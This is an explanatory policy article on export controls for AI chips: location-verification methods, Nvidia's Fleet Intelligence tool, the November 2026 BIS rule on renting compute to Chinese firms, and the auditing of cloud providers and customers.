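A GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres rather than hundreds of kilometres, but GPS was designed for people who want to know where they are. The receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so a smuggler who controls the receiver and its surroundings could falsify the report. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, which makes them easier to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem.

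Satellite signals are also weak, and a data centre's walls and metal racks often block them. An antenna would take up scarce space on the chip. Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the design document suggests adding them at data centres near a border, where timing is least useful, though the owner would have to install antennas.

Looking up a chip's internet address is even easier, and many websites estimate their visitors' locations this way. But a virtual private network can make a chip appear to be in another country, just as it does for people who use one to watch foreign television.

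### CSET's comparison

The fullest assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether its result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise discussed the results in an interview with Tavenner.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | Does it meet all four criteria? |
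|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector examines the chip on site | Yes |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends the chip to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches through a camera | No |
| Inventory-management tools | Software that keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| GPS | Satellite signals | No |
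| Network topology | The networks to which the chip connects | No |

According to Feldgoise, all five rejected methods fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise's rejection of mail-in inspection is surprising because Avellar and Grunewald expected it to be highly effective. The two reports may set different standards. A smuggler might be able to fly a chip back in time for an inspection, which is a serious weakness in a location check, but random requests could still make smuggling harder.

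To choose between the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections didn't beat pings in any of them. This is plausible because an inspector has to travel to each site, while a landmark can check thousands of chips in a morning and repeat the checks the next day. The number of scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they can cover every combination of prices and detection rates and still all miss a way of cheating that the model leaves out.

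CSET's proposal keeps inspectors, because a suspicious reading is only a sign to BIS that something may be wrong with a chip, and someone then has to go and look. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend using timing first to detect anomalies, then following up with a video or on-site inspection. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, so that companies selling the chips wouldn't control the evidence about them.

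CSET expects location verification to help enforcement by "generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers", but says the method also has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention. For example, it can't distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip. Feldgoise adds that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

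### What it would cost

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic two years earlier, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The two reports describe different systems. IAPS estimated the cost of a modest network of landmarks that would show only that chips weren't in forbidden countries. It expected several landmarks each to be enough for North America and Africa, which are far from China, with denser coverage in East Asia. CSET describes a central system that would record where every chip is supposed to be and send inspectors when one isn't there.

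AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At a guessed price of $200 a month each, 500 rented servers would cost $1.2 million a year, more than IAPS's total for several years. A hundred follow-up inspections, at a guessed $10,000 each, would add $1 million. The chip software may be cheap by comparison. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

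Even several million dollars a year is small beside the $1.7 billion of chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. But timing wouldn't have found those chips if they were sitting in boxes, as Nvidia says.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers could choose to install the software to monitor their chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the software infers a chip's location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's own servers. Its accuracy is about the same as that of other internet services, which suggests that it can usually identify the right country but little more.

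Nvidia presented the tool mainly as a way to manage large numbers of chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the service as free and available as an open-source project. Customers can see all their chips in one place, monitor the health of the machines and use cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress that the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says people at Nvidia had told him privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied.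 By then Nvidia was offering customers a tool that did much of the tracking, so the word "infeasible" is hard to understand unless it referred to resisting determined cheats.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier reported a claim of a smaller requirement, that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

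Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If all were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's stock by Epoch AI's figures. The requirement should increase that share, but Nvidia hasn't said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

Choosing foreign neoclouds makes sense because they are a good cover for smuggling, but it leaves out other buyers, such as resellers, universities, drone distributors and front companies that claim to be buying servers for their own research. A smuggler can avoid installing the software by describing his business differently.

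The tool is also less useful for older chips. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported before the launch that the feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, which has better security for attestation, and that Nvidia was examining options for earlier generations. A year later, Voltgrid News reported that attestation still worked only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100, H200 and A100, and therefore much of the hardware smuggled in 2024 and 2025. An owner could presumably still install the software on a server of H100s, but BIS would have less reason to trust the results.

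The customer also runs the software, and Nvidia runs the servers that time the replies. An honest cloud company in Johor will probably welcome the evidence. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt the tool if it helped get sales approved. For BIS, a favourable reading from this arrangement is stronger evidence than a signed statement from the buyer, but weaker than a reading from landmarks that neither buyer nor seller controls.

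### Chips that don't reply

Timing can locate a chip only when it is switched on and can reach a landmark. A chip spends weeks in transit and storage between the factory and the data centre, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method reveals little about its location during that time. Much of the alleged smuggling took place in this period. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China soon after delivery, so they might never have replied to a landmark from Company-1's data centre.

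A smuggler can also install the chips in Shenzhen and keep them off the public internet, because training a model requires fast connections between the chips but not a connection to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. The last reading, taken in Johor in March, would still be correct for that month but would not show that the chips had since moved.

A missed reply can also be evidence of smuggling, if chips are required to reply regularly and BIS knows which ones to expect. In an invented example, a million chips must reply once a week. One week, 20,000 legally held chips miss the deadline because they are broken, in storage or waiting for a building, and so do 5,000 that were smuggled to China. Only one silent chip in five is smuggled, which is too small a share to justify a raid. Three months later, perhaps only 2,000 of the legally held chips are still silent, along with all 5,000 smuggled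 ones, so the smuggled share has risen to 71 per cent. BIS would therefore do better to wait and ask questions than to react to every missed reply. It could also check whether chips went silent together. If 800 chips from one buyer stop replying over the same weekend, a common cause is more likely than separate hardware failures.

To avoid wrongly suspecting honest owners, the design document proposes that they report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. A chip would also be flagged only after suspicious readings over hours or days, because a damaged cable can force a whole city's traffic onto a longer route.

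Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, describes a different approach in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Neighbouring systems contact one another and register when one is missing. This shows that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group at once to avoid detection. The method might catch someone who takes ten servers out of a hall of a thousand, but it wouldn't catch a company that ships the entire order to China before plugging anything in.

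### Security and privacy objections

Some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption chip that would have given officials a way to read private communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports location checks, responds in AI Frontiers that timing a chip's reply would not reveal the customer's data or work, or even the chip's exact location. He is right about the bare exchange of a challenge and a signature, because a landmark receives only a signed random number and the time it took to arrive.

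Fleet Intelligence gathers more than that because it also monitors the machines' health. A cloud company might reasonably not want its supplier, or the US government, to know how many of its chips are running and when. Publishing the code helps because customers can check what the software sends. They could also ask for a version that only answers challenges.

China's government raised the most prominent security objection. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The company also argued against requiring such features, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

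Supporters of the checks say they don't want those things either. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which means disabling a chip outside a permitted area. Burga says in Semiconductor Engineering that a mechanism for shutting chips down remotely could fall into the wrong hands, whereas verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface".

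Using landmarks to check a chip's location adds some risk for the data centre's owner, who normally blocks unexpected messages from outside but must let the landmarks' messages through. The owner must also run and update extra software. The added risk is small for a commercial cloud company that already exchanges traffic with thousands of customers. It is considerable for a bank or a defence laboratory that deliberately keeps its cluster off the internet, and an inspection might suit both sides better there. CSET would let companies choose their own method during an initial testing period, which should allow for such cases.

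A technical answer is unlikely to satisfy Beijing, though, because a Chinese official who distrusts an American chip has no particular reason to trust an American explanation of its software. Nvidia therefore faces a real commercial risk even if the security risk is slight. The commercial risk matters less with the customers that the November requirement covers, because most of them would lose far more by being cut off from Nvidia's chips than by revealing roughly where the chips are.

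*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, raised a different kind of objection, that tracking chips in real time wasn't feasible at scale. A tool that covers 100,000 chips has weakened that claim, although millions of chips and hostile owners would be much harder to handle. The article also argued that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it, and that point has held up better.

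## Finding out who uses the chips and for what

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 8,000 H100s in its Johor data centre, the location listed in its paperwork. An inspector finds every serial number he asks for, and the chips reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. But a company in Shanghai has rented all 8,000 and is training a language model on them over the network. No chip has moved or changed owner, so the shipping records, the inspection and the timings would look the same if the customer were a Malaysian bank. To find out who is using the chips, investigators need records of the service the data centre sells.

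### Why renting was legal for so long

Before November 2026 this rental would generally have been legal. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud wasn't subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also didn't consider it an export when a company let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS was regulating the movement of goods and technology, and a customer who received only the results of a calculation got neither.

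The ownership rule of October 2023 didn't change this, because it depended on who the chips were for when they were shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located in another country. A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a licence to put 8,000 H100s in its own building in Johor, but not to rent the same number from a Malaysian company there.

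Chinese companies rented access to AI chips. Megaspeed supplied Alibaba and others from data centres in South-East Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American*, several news reports in November 2025 described Chinese companies using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through the cloud when they couldn't buy them. ChinaTalk's estimate that about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad were available to Chinese companies suggests that these weren't isolated cases.

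BIS could still forbid remote access as a condition of an individual licence. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, it had also announced in May 2025 that American individuals and companies might need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in an arms-embargoed country if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a provider could train a commercial chatbot for a Shanghai company without violating either restriction.

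### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS attached the new control to the chips' end use rather than declaring remote access to be an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

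If the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs the licence. The control also covers indirect access, so it still applies if the Johor company rents its chips to a reseller in Singapore, which then rents them to the company in Shanghai.

"Significant" means a combined TPP, BIS's performance score for chips, of more than 12 million. The H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is:

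12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

By Epoch AI's conversion, about 300 B200s would have the same computing power. They would fit in 38 eight-chip servers, so a fairly small data centre can cross the threshold.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. It is less clear whether operators must also add up the computing power they supply to different customers. BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies", but its description of the control refers to supplying "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. A careful operator will count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

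The rule gives different parties different facts to establish:

| Party | When it has to know | What it has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter or reseller of the chips | At the time of the sale | Whether the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies covered by the rule |
| Data centre's operator | Whenever its customers or their use of the chips change | Each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and the total computing power such customers can use |
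| Operator with a customer who claims the recommender exemption | While the customer uses the chips | Whether the system really is a commercial recommender |

BIS requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls any part of them, even through other companies. This is broader than the headquarters test. A Singaporean company with a Chinese investor may not need a licence to rent the chips, but the data centre operator has to look into the investor to find out whether it does.

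The *de minimis* exemption doesn't apply either. It normally frees a foreign-made product from the EAR if the product has only a small share of controlled American content, but a Taiwanese server maker that knows about the forbidden use can't rely on it for a server containing covered chips.

BIS reviews applications to rent out chips case by case. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy 800 H100s, but not if a Malaysian cloud company applies to rent it the same chips. One reason for the difference might be that a licensed provider can cut the customer off later, whereas chips are hard to recover after a sale.

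Data centres already supplying such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day exemption. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

### Whether BIS has the authority

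The legal difficulty is in extending controls from chips to computing power. BIS can point to its own definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in end use even if the goods don't move. The end use of the Johor company's chips arguably changes when the company starts renting to Shanghai. A company challenging the rule could answer that cloud providers change customers constantly, and that BIS told them in 2009 and again in 2014 that their service wasn't subject to the regulations. Wiley thinks the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

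Morrison Foerster also call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the old opinions has a good argument that it did nothing wrong, at least if it had no reason to suspect military use.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which has added to the unease about it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS issued the rule under its own name, so its origin doesn't make it invalid. But the details may be harder to get right, because BIS's staff will have to answer questions about a text they didn't write.

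The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would remove much of the doubt. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where it is installed. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as reported by Williams (2026) in *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud*. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), the modified bill would prohibit foreign entities from obtaining such access without a BIS licence. BIS could then regulate the access itself, without having to argue that a new customer amounts to a transfer of the chips.

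Supporters say the bill closes a loophole. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, argues that foreign adversaries shouldn't be able to use over a network the technology they are barred from acquiring physically. Opponents of the November rule can ask why Congress would need to close the loophole if BIS could do it alone. The question is awkward for BIS, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since legislators often pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The Senate was still considering its version in the summer of 2026.

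Another gap concerns chips that never leave the United States. Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers all involve another country. If a data centre in Texas buys American chips at home and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, it isn't obvious that any of these has taken place. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act to deal with Chinese companies that rent restricted chips from American cloud providers, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The bill would give providers tools to flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse, according to *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (Select Committee on China, 2026).

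### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

Even full legal authority would not let BIS see what a Malaysian data centre is doing. Its main leverage over the operator is the supply of new chips, which may be why the text includes a threat of future export restrictions for latecomers. A company that plans to expand every year will take that threat more seriously than one that already has all the chips it wants, though even the second company will eventually need replacements.

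The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give Malaysia a reason to investigate its own data centres, where it has far more legal power than BIS, but its investigators would still need evidence to examine.

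The legal uncertainty may also last for some time. A foreign data centre that depends on American chips has a strong reason not to sue the agency that licenses them. An American cloud company with large data centres abroad could better afford a lawsuit, but it would have to consider its many other dealings with the government.

### What a cloud provider can see

The provider has the best view of how customers use its chips. It has to decide which machines each customer gets, charge for them and keep them running, and all of this leaves records.

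| Record | What the provider can learn from it | What it usually can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Account and contract | The customer's stated name, owners and contact people | Whether the customer is acting for somebody else |
| Payments | Which bank account paid | Who supplied the money |
| Allotment logs | Which chips the customer had, and for how long | What the customer ran on them |
| Utilisation and power readings | How busy the chips were | Why they were busy |
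| Network traffic | How much data moved, when, and to which internet addresses | The contents, if the customer encrypted them |

The customer's code and data would be more informative, but the provider usually can't read them or has promised not to. Many large customers rent whole servers and install their own software, so the provider mostly supplies power, cooling and a network connection. Newer AI chips can also keep a customer's data encrypted while processing it. Banks and hospitals want this protection for ordinary reasons, so using it isn't a reason for suspicion.

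The provider sees more if it sells a finished service, such as training a model on files that the customer uploads. Its software then handles the files, so the provider knows at least what type of model it is training. A Chinese developer with its own engineers has little need for such a service.

### Auditing the computing power

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing power that a provider has allotted to each customer. The provider collects its allotment logs, bills and usage readings, adds up all of a customer's jobs, and reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To calculate each total, it uses this formula:

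operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's software achieves. Even good training software falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another.

For the Shanghai company in the example, suppose the audit covers 8,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 60 days have 5,184,000 seconds:

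989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 5,184,000 × 8,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The customer would have used 11.5 million chip-hours, which is enough for a large training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported needing about 2.8 million for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 made for China. But the figure doesn't show that the customer trained a large model. The customer could have spent the two months running an existing chatbot for a very large number of users, or training fifty small models, or could have wasted much of the time on a run that failed.

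The total also depends on two inputs that the auditor may have to guess:

| Assumption | Operations in 60 days |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 20% utilisation | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 60% utilisation | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a standard assumption or estimate utilisation from power consumption. High power consumption can indicate heavy computation, but inefficient software can also cause it. The customer chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and that choice alone can double the result. An auditor should therefore report a range and treat the number of chip-hours as more reliable.

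The auditor needs neither input for the November rule. The threshold of 12 million TPP limits how much computing power customers can use at one time, which the auditor can work out from the chip model and the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say that the total number of operations is relevant to limits on training runs, and the rate of operations to limits on what a provider may supply.

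A half-yearly total can hide a breach of the rule. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days and nothing for the rest of the six months. Its average over the six months is about 660 chips, below the threshold of 760, even though it exceeded that threshold for 60 days. To detect the breach, BIS would also need the customer's peak allotment and its dates.

The opposite problem is a customer that stays just under the threshold for a long time. With 750 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and would need 21 months to match what the 8,000 chips did in 60 days. That is probably too slow for a frontier developer, whose competitors would release several models in the meantime, so the threshold does constrain such developers.

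The customer could also rent 750 chips from each of eleven unrelated providers and have more than 8,000 in all. If the sites don't work together, each provider can correctly report that it is below the threshold. Training one large model this way is hard because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but much other work divides easily among separate sites, such as testing different versions of a model or generating practice problems for it.

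To catch such customers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. Eleven providers could then notice that they had the same customer. They would be less likely to notice if the customer used eleven shell companies with different names, unless they also compared owners and payments. Sharing would also show each provider's competitors who its best customers are. A neutral body could limit this by collecting the reports and announcing only the matches.

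### Checking the provider's figures

The provider writes the logs, and it loses a large customer if they show a violation. It could leave the Shanghai company out of them. An auditor should therefore start with the chips in the building and ask the provider to account for all of each chip's time.

If the data centre has 10,000 H100s, it has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 60 days. Suppose the provider reports 3 million for its Malaysian customers and says the other chips were idle. The servers would need about 12.5 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the electricity company's meter readings, which the provider can't easily change, show that the servers drew 11 megawatts throughout, the chips weren't idle, and the provider has to explain who was using them.

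The auditor can also compare the logs with the provider's income. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the Shanghai company's 11.5 million chip-hours would cost about $23 million. A payment of that size is hard to hide in a medium-sized company's accounts, though the customer might pay through an affiliate or describe the payment as a loan.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and "relatively invasive". That seems right for audits that cover every customer's jobs in full. To check compliance with the November rule alone, an auditor could start with a list of customers, their ultimate parents and the largest number of chips each customer had, which would reveal much less about the customers' work.

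### Checking the customer

A provider checks its customers' names and owners much as a chip seller does, but it deals with each customer for as long as the rental lasts, so it can repeat the ownership check every few months and watch for changes in who pays. If the answers stop making sense, the provider can suspend the account the same day, while a seller who discovers the same problem may have to look for the servers it sold in another country.

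A large bill also gives the provider a reason to ask where the money comes from and who will use the model, for example when a Singaporean company with two employees spends $23 million in two months. Login records may help if the customer's engineers connect openly from Chinese internet addresses, but if they use a virtual private network, the provider sees only the network's address. Their working hours also reveal little, because Singapore, Malaysia and China share a time zone.

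The hardest case is a customer that really is Singaporean but does the work for someone else. The Shanghai company could pay it to train a model and send over the finished weights. The November rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so BIS evidently had this arrangement in mind. But the provider's records would show a Singaporean company, owned by Singaporeans, whose own engineers used the chips. The evidence would be in the customer's contract with the Shanghai company, which the provider might never have seen.

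Like a chip seller, a provider can compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing power. To limit the work, they would have providers check only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter, and adjust that number as chips improve.

The license terms in the Federal Register already require Chinese recipients of H200s to screen their remote customers. A Chinese cloud company therefore has to screen other Chinese companies, some of which its government may want it to serve. A Malaysian provider is under less government pressure to serve such companies, so its checks should be more believable.

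### Monitoring what the chips are doing

A provider might be able to infer the type of work from power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in sync and exchange results after each step, so power use and the traffic between chips tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm for weeks. A public chatbot receives requests from outside, usually more in the daytime than at night. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already monitors the health of machines, and a provider could collect similar readings itself.

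These patterns are less distinct than they used to be. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, so a training run includes much of the same computing work as running a chatbot. A customer who knows what the provider is looking for could also create false traffic or divide a run into shorter jobs, so monitoring would probably work best on customers who have no reason to hide what they are doing.

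The exemption for recommender systems still gives the provider a reason to try to find out what its chips are used for. A provider that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop needs a licence if the shop uses them to train a language model, but not if it uses them to recommend products. The provider could ask for a description of the system and check whether the traffic follows the shop's busy hours. But a shop might plausibly retrain its recommender every night, which wouldn't follow those hours, and run a chatbot during the day, which would.

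An auditor could settle many such questions by reading the code, but confidentiality is a serious obstacle. The code and training data may be a developer's most valuable property, and the data may include private messages or medical files that the developer cannot legally share. Some large cloud providers develop AI models themselves, so customers who let them inspect the code would be showing trade secrets to a competitor. An independent auditor bound to secrecy would help with that, but a Chinese company is unlikely to trust one that reports to the US government.

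It makes sense to request more intrusive evidence only when simpler records justify it. BIS can apply the 12 million threshold with a customer list and a count of chips. Power and traffic readings might be justified if a customer claims the exemption, and inspecting the customer's code might be justified if those readings contradict the claim. Routine access to everyone's code would drive honest customers to providers that don't allow it.

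### Evidence of military use

None of these records can normally show that a customer is working for an army. An image-recognition program may look much the same whether it finds tumours or tanks, and an auditor with the code might still need the training pictures to tell the difference.

Military work may also use too few chips to reach the threshold. Suppose a Chinese defence institute hires a civilian university to develop software that finds ships in satellite pictures. The university rents 64 H100s, about a twelfth of the threshold. The provider sees an academic customer, a modest bill and encrypted files, none of which would prompt it to ask about military use. Avellar and Grunewald add that people working on weapons of mass destruction might get enough computing power in their own country or from smugglers, without renting any abroad.

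Military use of a large general-purpose model might not begin until after the rental has ended. The Shanghai company could truthfully describe its model as a commercial assistant, train it in Johor and copy the weights to China. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in eight minutes. If the army adopts the model a year later, it will run on computers in China, and the Johor data centre will have no record of its military use.

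BIS designed the November rule so that it wouldn't have to prove military use. It justifies the rule only on the grounds that this much computing power *could* support military work. The licence requirement therefore depends on where the customer is headquartered and the number of chips, which are much easier to establish than what the customer will use them for. The drawback is that the rule covers a Shanghai company with a harmless translation service but not the university with 64 chips.

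An American provider might still break the law by supporting the university's work. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* restricts some help with forbidden end uses when other rules don't already require a licence. But under BIS's May 2025 statement on training AI models, the licence requirement depends on whether the provider knows about the military or weapons purpose. A provider probably knows if its salesman has read the university's contract with the defence institute, but probably doesn't if it offers every customer encryption and never hears about the navy.

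Investigators are therefore more likely to find evidence of military use outside the data centre, in procurement notices, research papers, emails or intelligence. C4ADS and WireScreen found military buyers of chips in Chinese procurement records, and a notice for a finished AI system could also reveal a customer. Once investigators have such a lead, the provider's records become more useful. If the defence institute signed its contract in March, the university rented the chips in April, and the institute's bank paid the bill, the three records together would be strong evidence. The provider would need to have kept its logs until investigators asked for them.

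## Who should have to know and report

US law doesn't generally require anyone to track an AI chip's location after it is sold, so a server can pass through several law-abiding owners until none of them knows where it is. Most proposals for closing this gap would require someone to know the location, but they differ on who that should be.

### The candidates

| Party | What it can find out | Why it might stay silent | Main cost | After a resale |
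|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Its own customer, the quantity and the delivery address | A report may cost it a customer | Following up old sales | It hears nothing unless the buyer tells it |
| Final customer | Where each chip is and who uses it | A dishonest customer would be reporting itself | Keeping an inventory | Its knowledge stops, and the new owner has to take over |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | The identity of every chip it made, and readings from chips that run its software | It earns money from the sale | Servers and staff, spread over millions of chips | It can still recognise the chip but may not know the new owner |
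| Independent auditor | Whatever it has the right to inspect | The company it inspects may be paying it | Site visits | Its contract may end |
| BIS | Licences, export filings and intelligence | Political pressure to keep trade moving | Public money and scarce staff | It keeps its legal powers but may never hear of the sale |

The final customer knows the most and could report most easily. An honest cloud company in Johor already has an inventory, because it needs one to bill its customers and repair its machines. But a smuggler can submit a false inventory just as easily, so the customer's report is useful mainly as something for another party to check.

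An exporter can't track chips after the first resale, but a chip designer can keep some contact with them for years. Nvidia could compare a chip's signed replies with its own sales records, whoever owned the chip, and stop supplying a company that wouldn't explain a discrepancy. Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed shows why BIS might not want to depend on Nvidia's judgement. A legal duty to report would help, because Nvidia would then risk a penalty for keeping quiet.

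Cost doesn't rule out any of these parties. At the high end of an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer, 500 timing servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $12.5 million a year in total, which is trivial for Nvidia and affordable for BIS. BIS would have more trouble finding staff to follow up odd readings.

### CSET's case for one responsible body

CSET recommends making a single body responsible for each chip. That body would know where the chip is supposed to be, verify its location, and report when the chip is somewhere else, no matter how many times it had changed hands. CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as possible candidates.

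The 200 chips went from the cloud company in Johor to a firm in Penang and then, supposedly, to a company in Jakarta. If each seller is responsible only for its own customer, the server maker tracks the cloud company, the cloud company tracks the Penang firm, and the Penang firm tracks the Jakarta company. When one of the chips stops responding, the server maker may not know that it ever left Johor, and the Penang firm may have closed down. A single body would have one record for the chip and could go straight to its last known holder.

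Like a central register of chips, this arrangement would depend on owners to report their sales. Honest owners would have a good reason to report promptly, because they would otherwise have to answer for chips they no longer held, but a shell company that plans to disappear would have no such reason.

CSET would leave the timing to an independent third party, which would make the chip designer a more acceptable choice for the central role. If Nvidia had to report missing chips but someone else also held the readings, Nvidia would find it hard to overlook a bad one. The designer would bring the technical staff that BIS lacks, and BIS could spend its time on cases where the readings and explanations didn't match.

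Foreign buyers might prefer to report to an independent company rather than to Nvidia or the US government. But an independent company would need a contract, a source of income and a legal right to demand answers from chip owners in dozens of countries. Nvidia can already demand answers from anyone who wants more chips.

### Accredited auditors

Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting private auditors. Grunewald proposes one in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. The importer would hire an auditing firm, and BIS would approve the firm and its plan for detecting diversion. The firm would make random visits to data centres, count the servers and examine a few closely. It could also develop cheaper methods if BIS approved them. Grunewald suggests that accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, or new specialists could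 do the work.

BIS could require an auditor as a condition of a licence, or create a licence exception for buyers who hire one. Under the exception, a Malaysian company that now has to wait for a licence could buy its chips at once and pay for inspections afterwards. BIS would give up the chance to refuse the sale in advance, but would get much better evidence of what happened to the chips. That seems a good exchange for an established data centre, but it may not be for a company founded last month, because an inspector might discover that the chips were gone only after BIS could no longer stop the sale.

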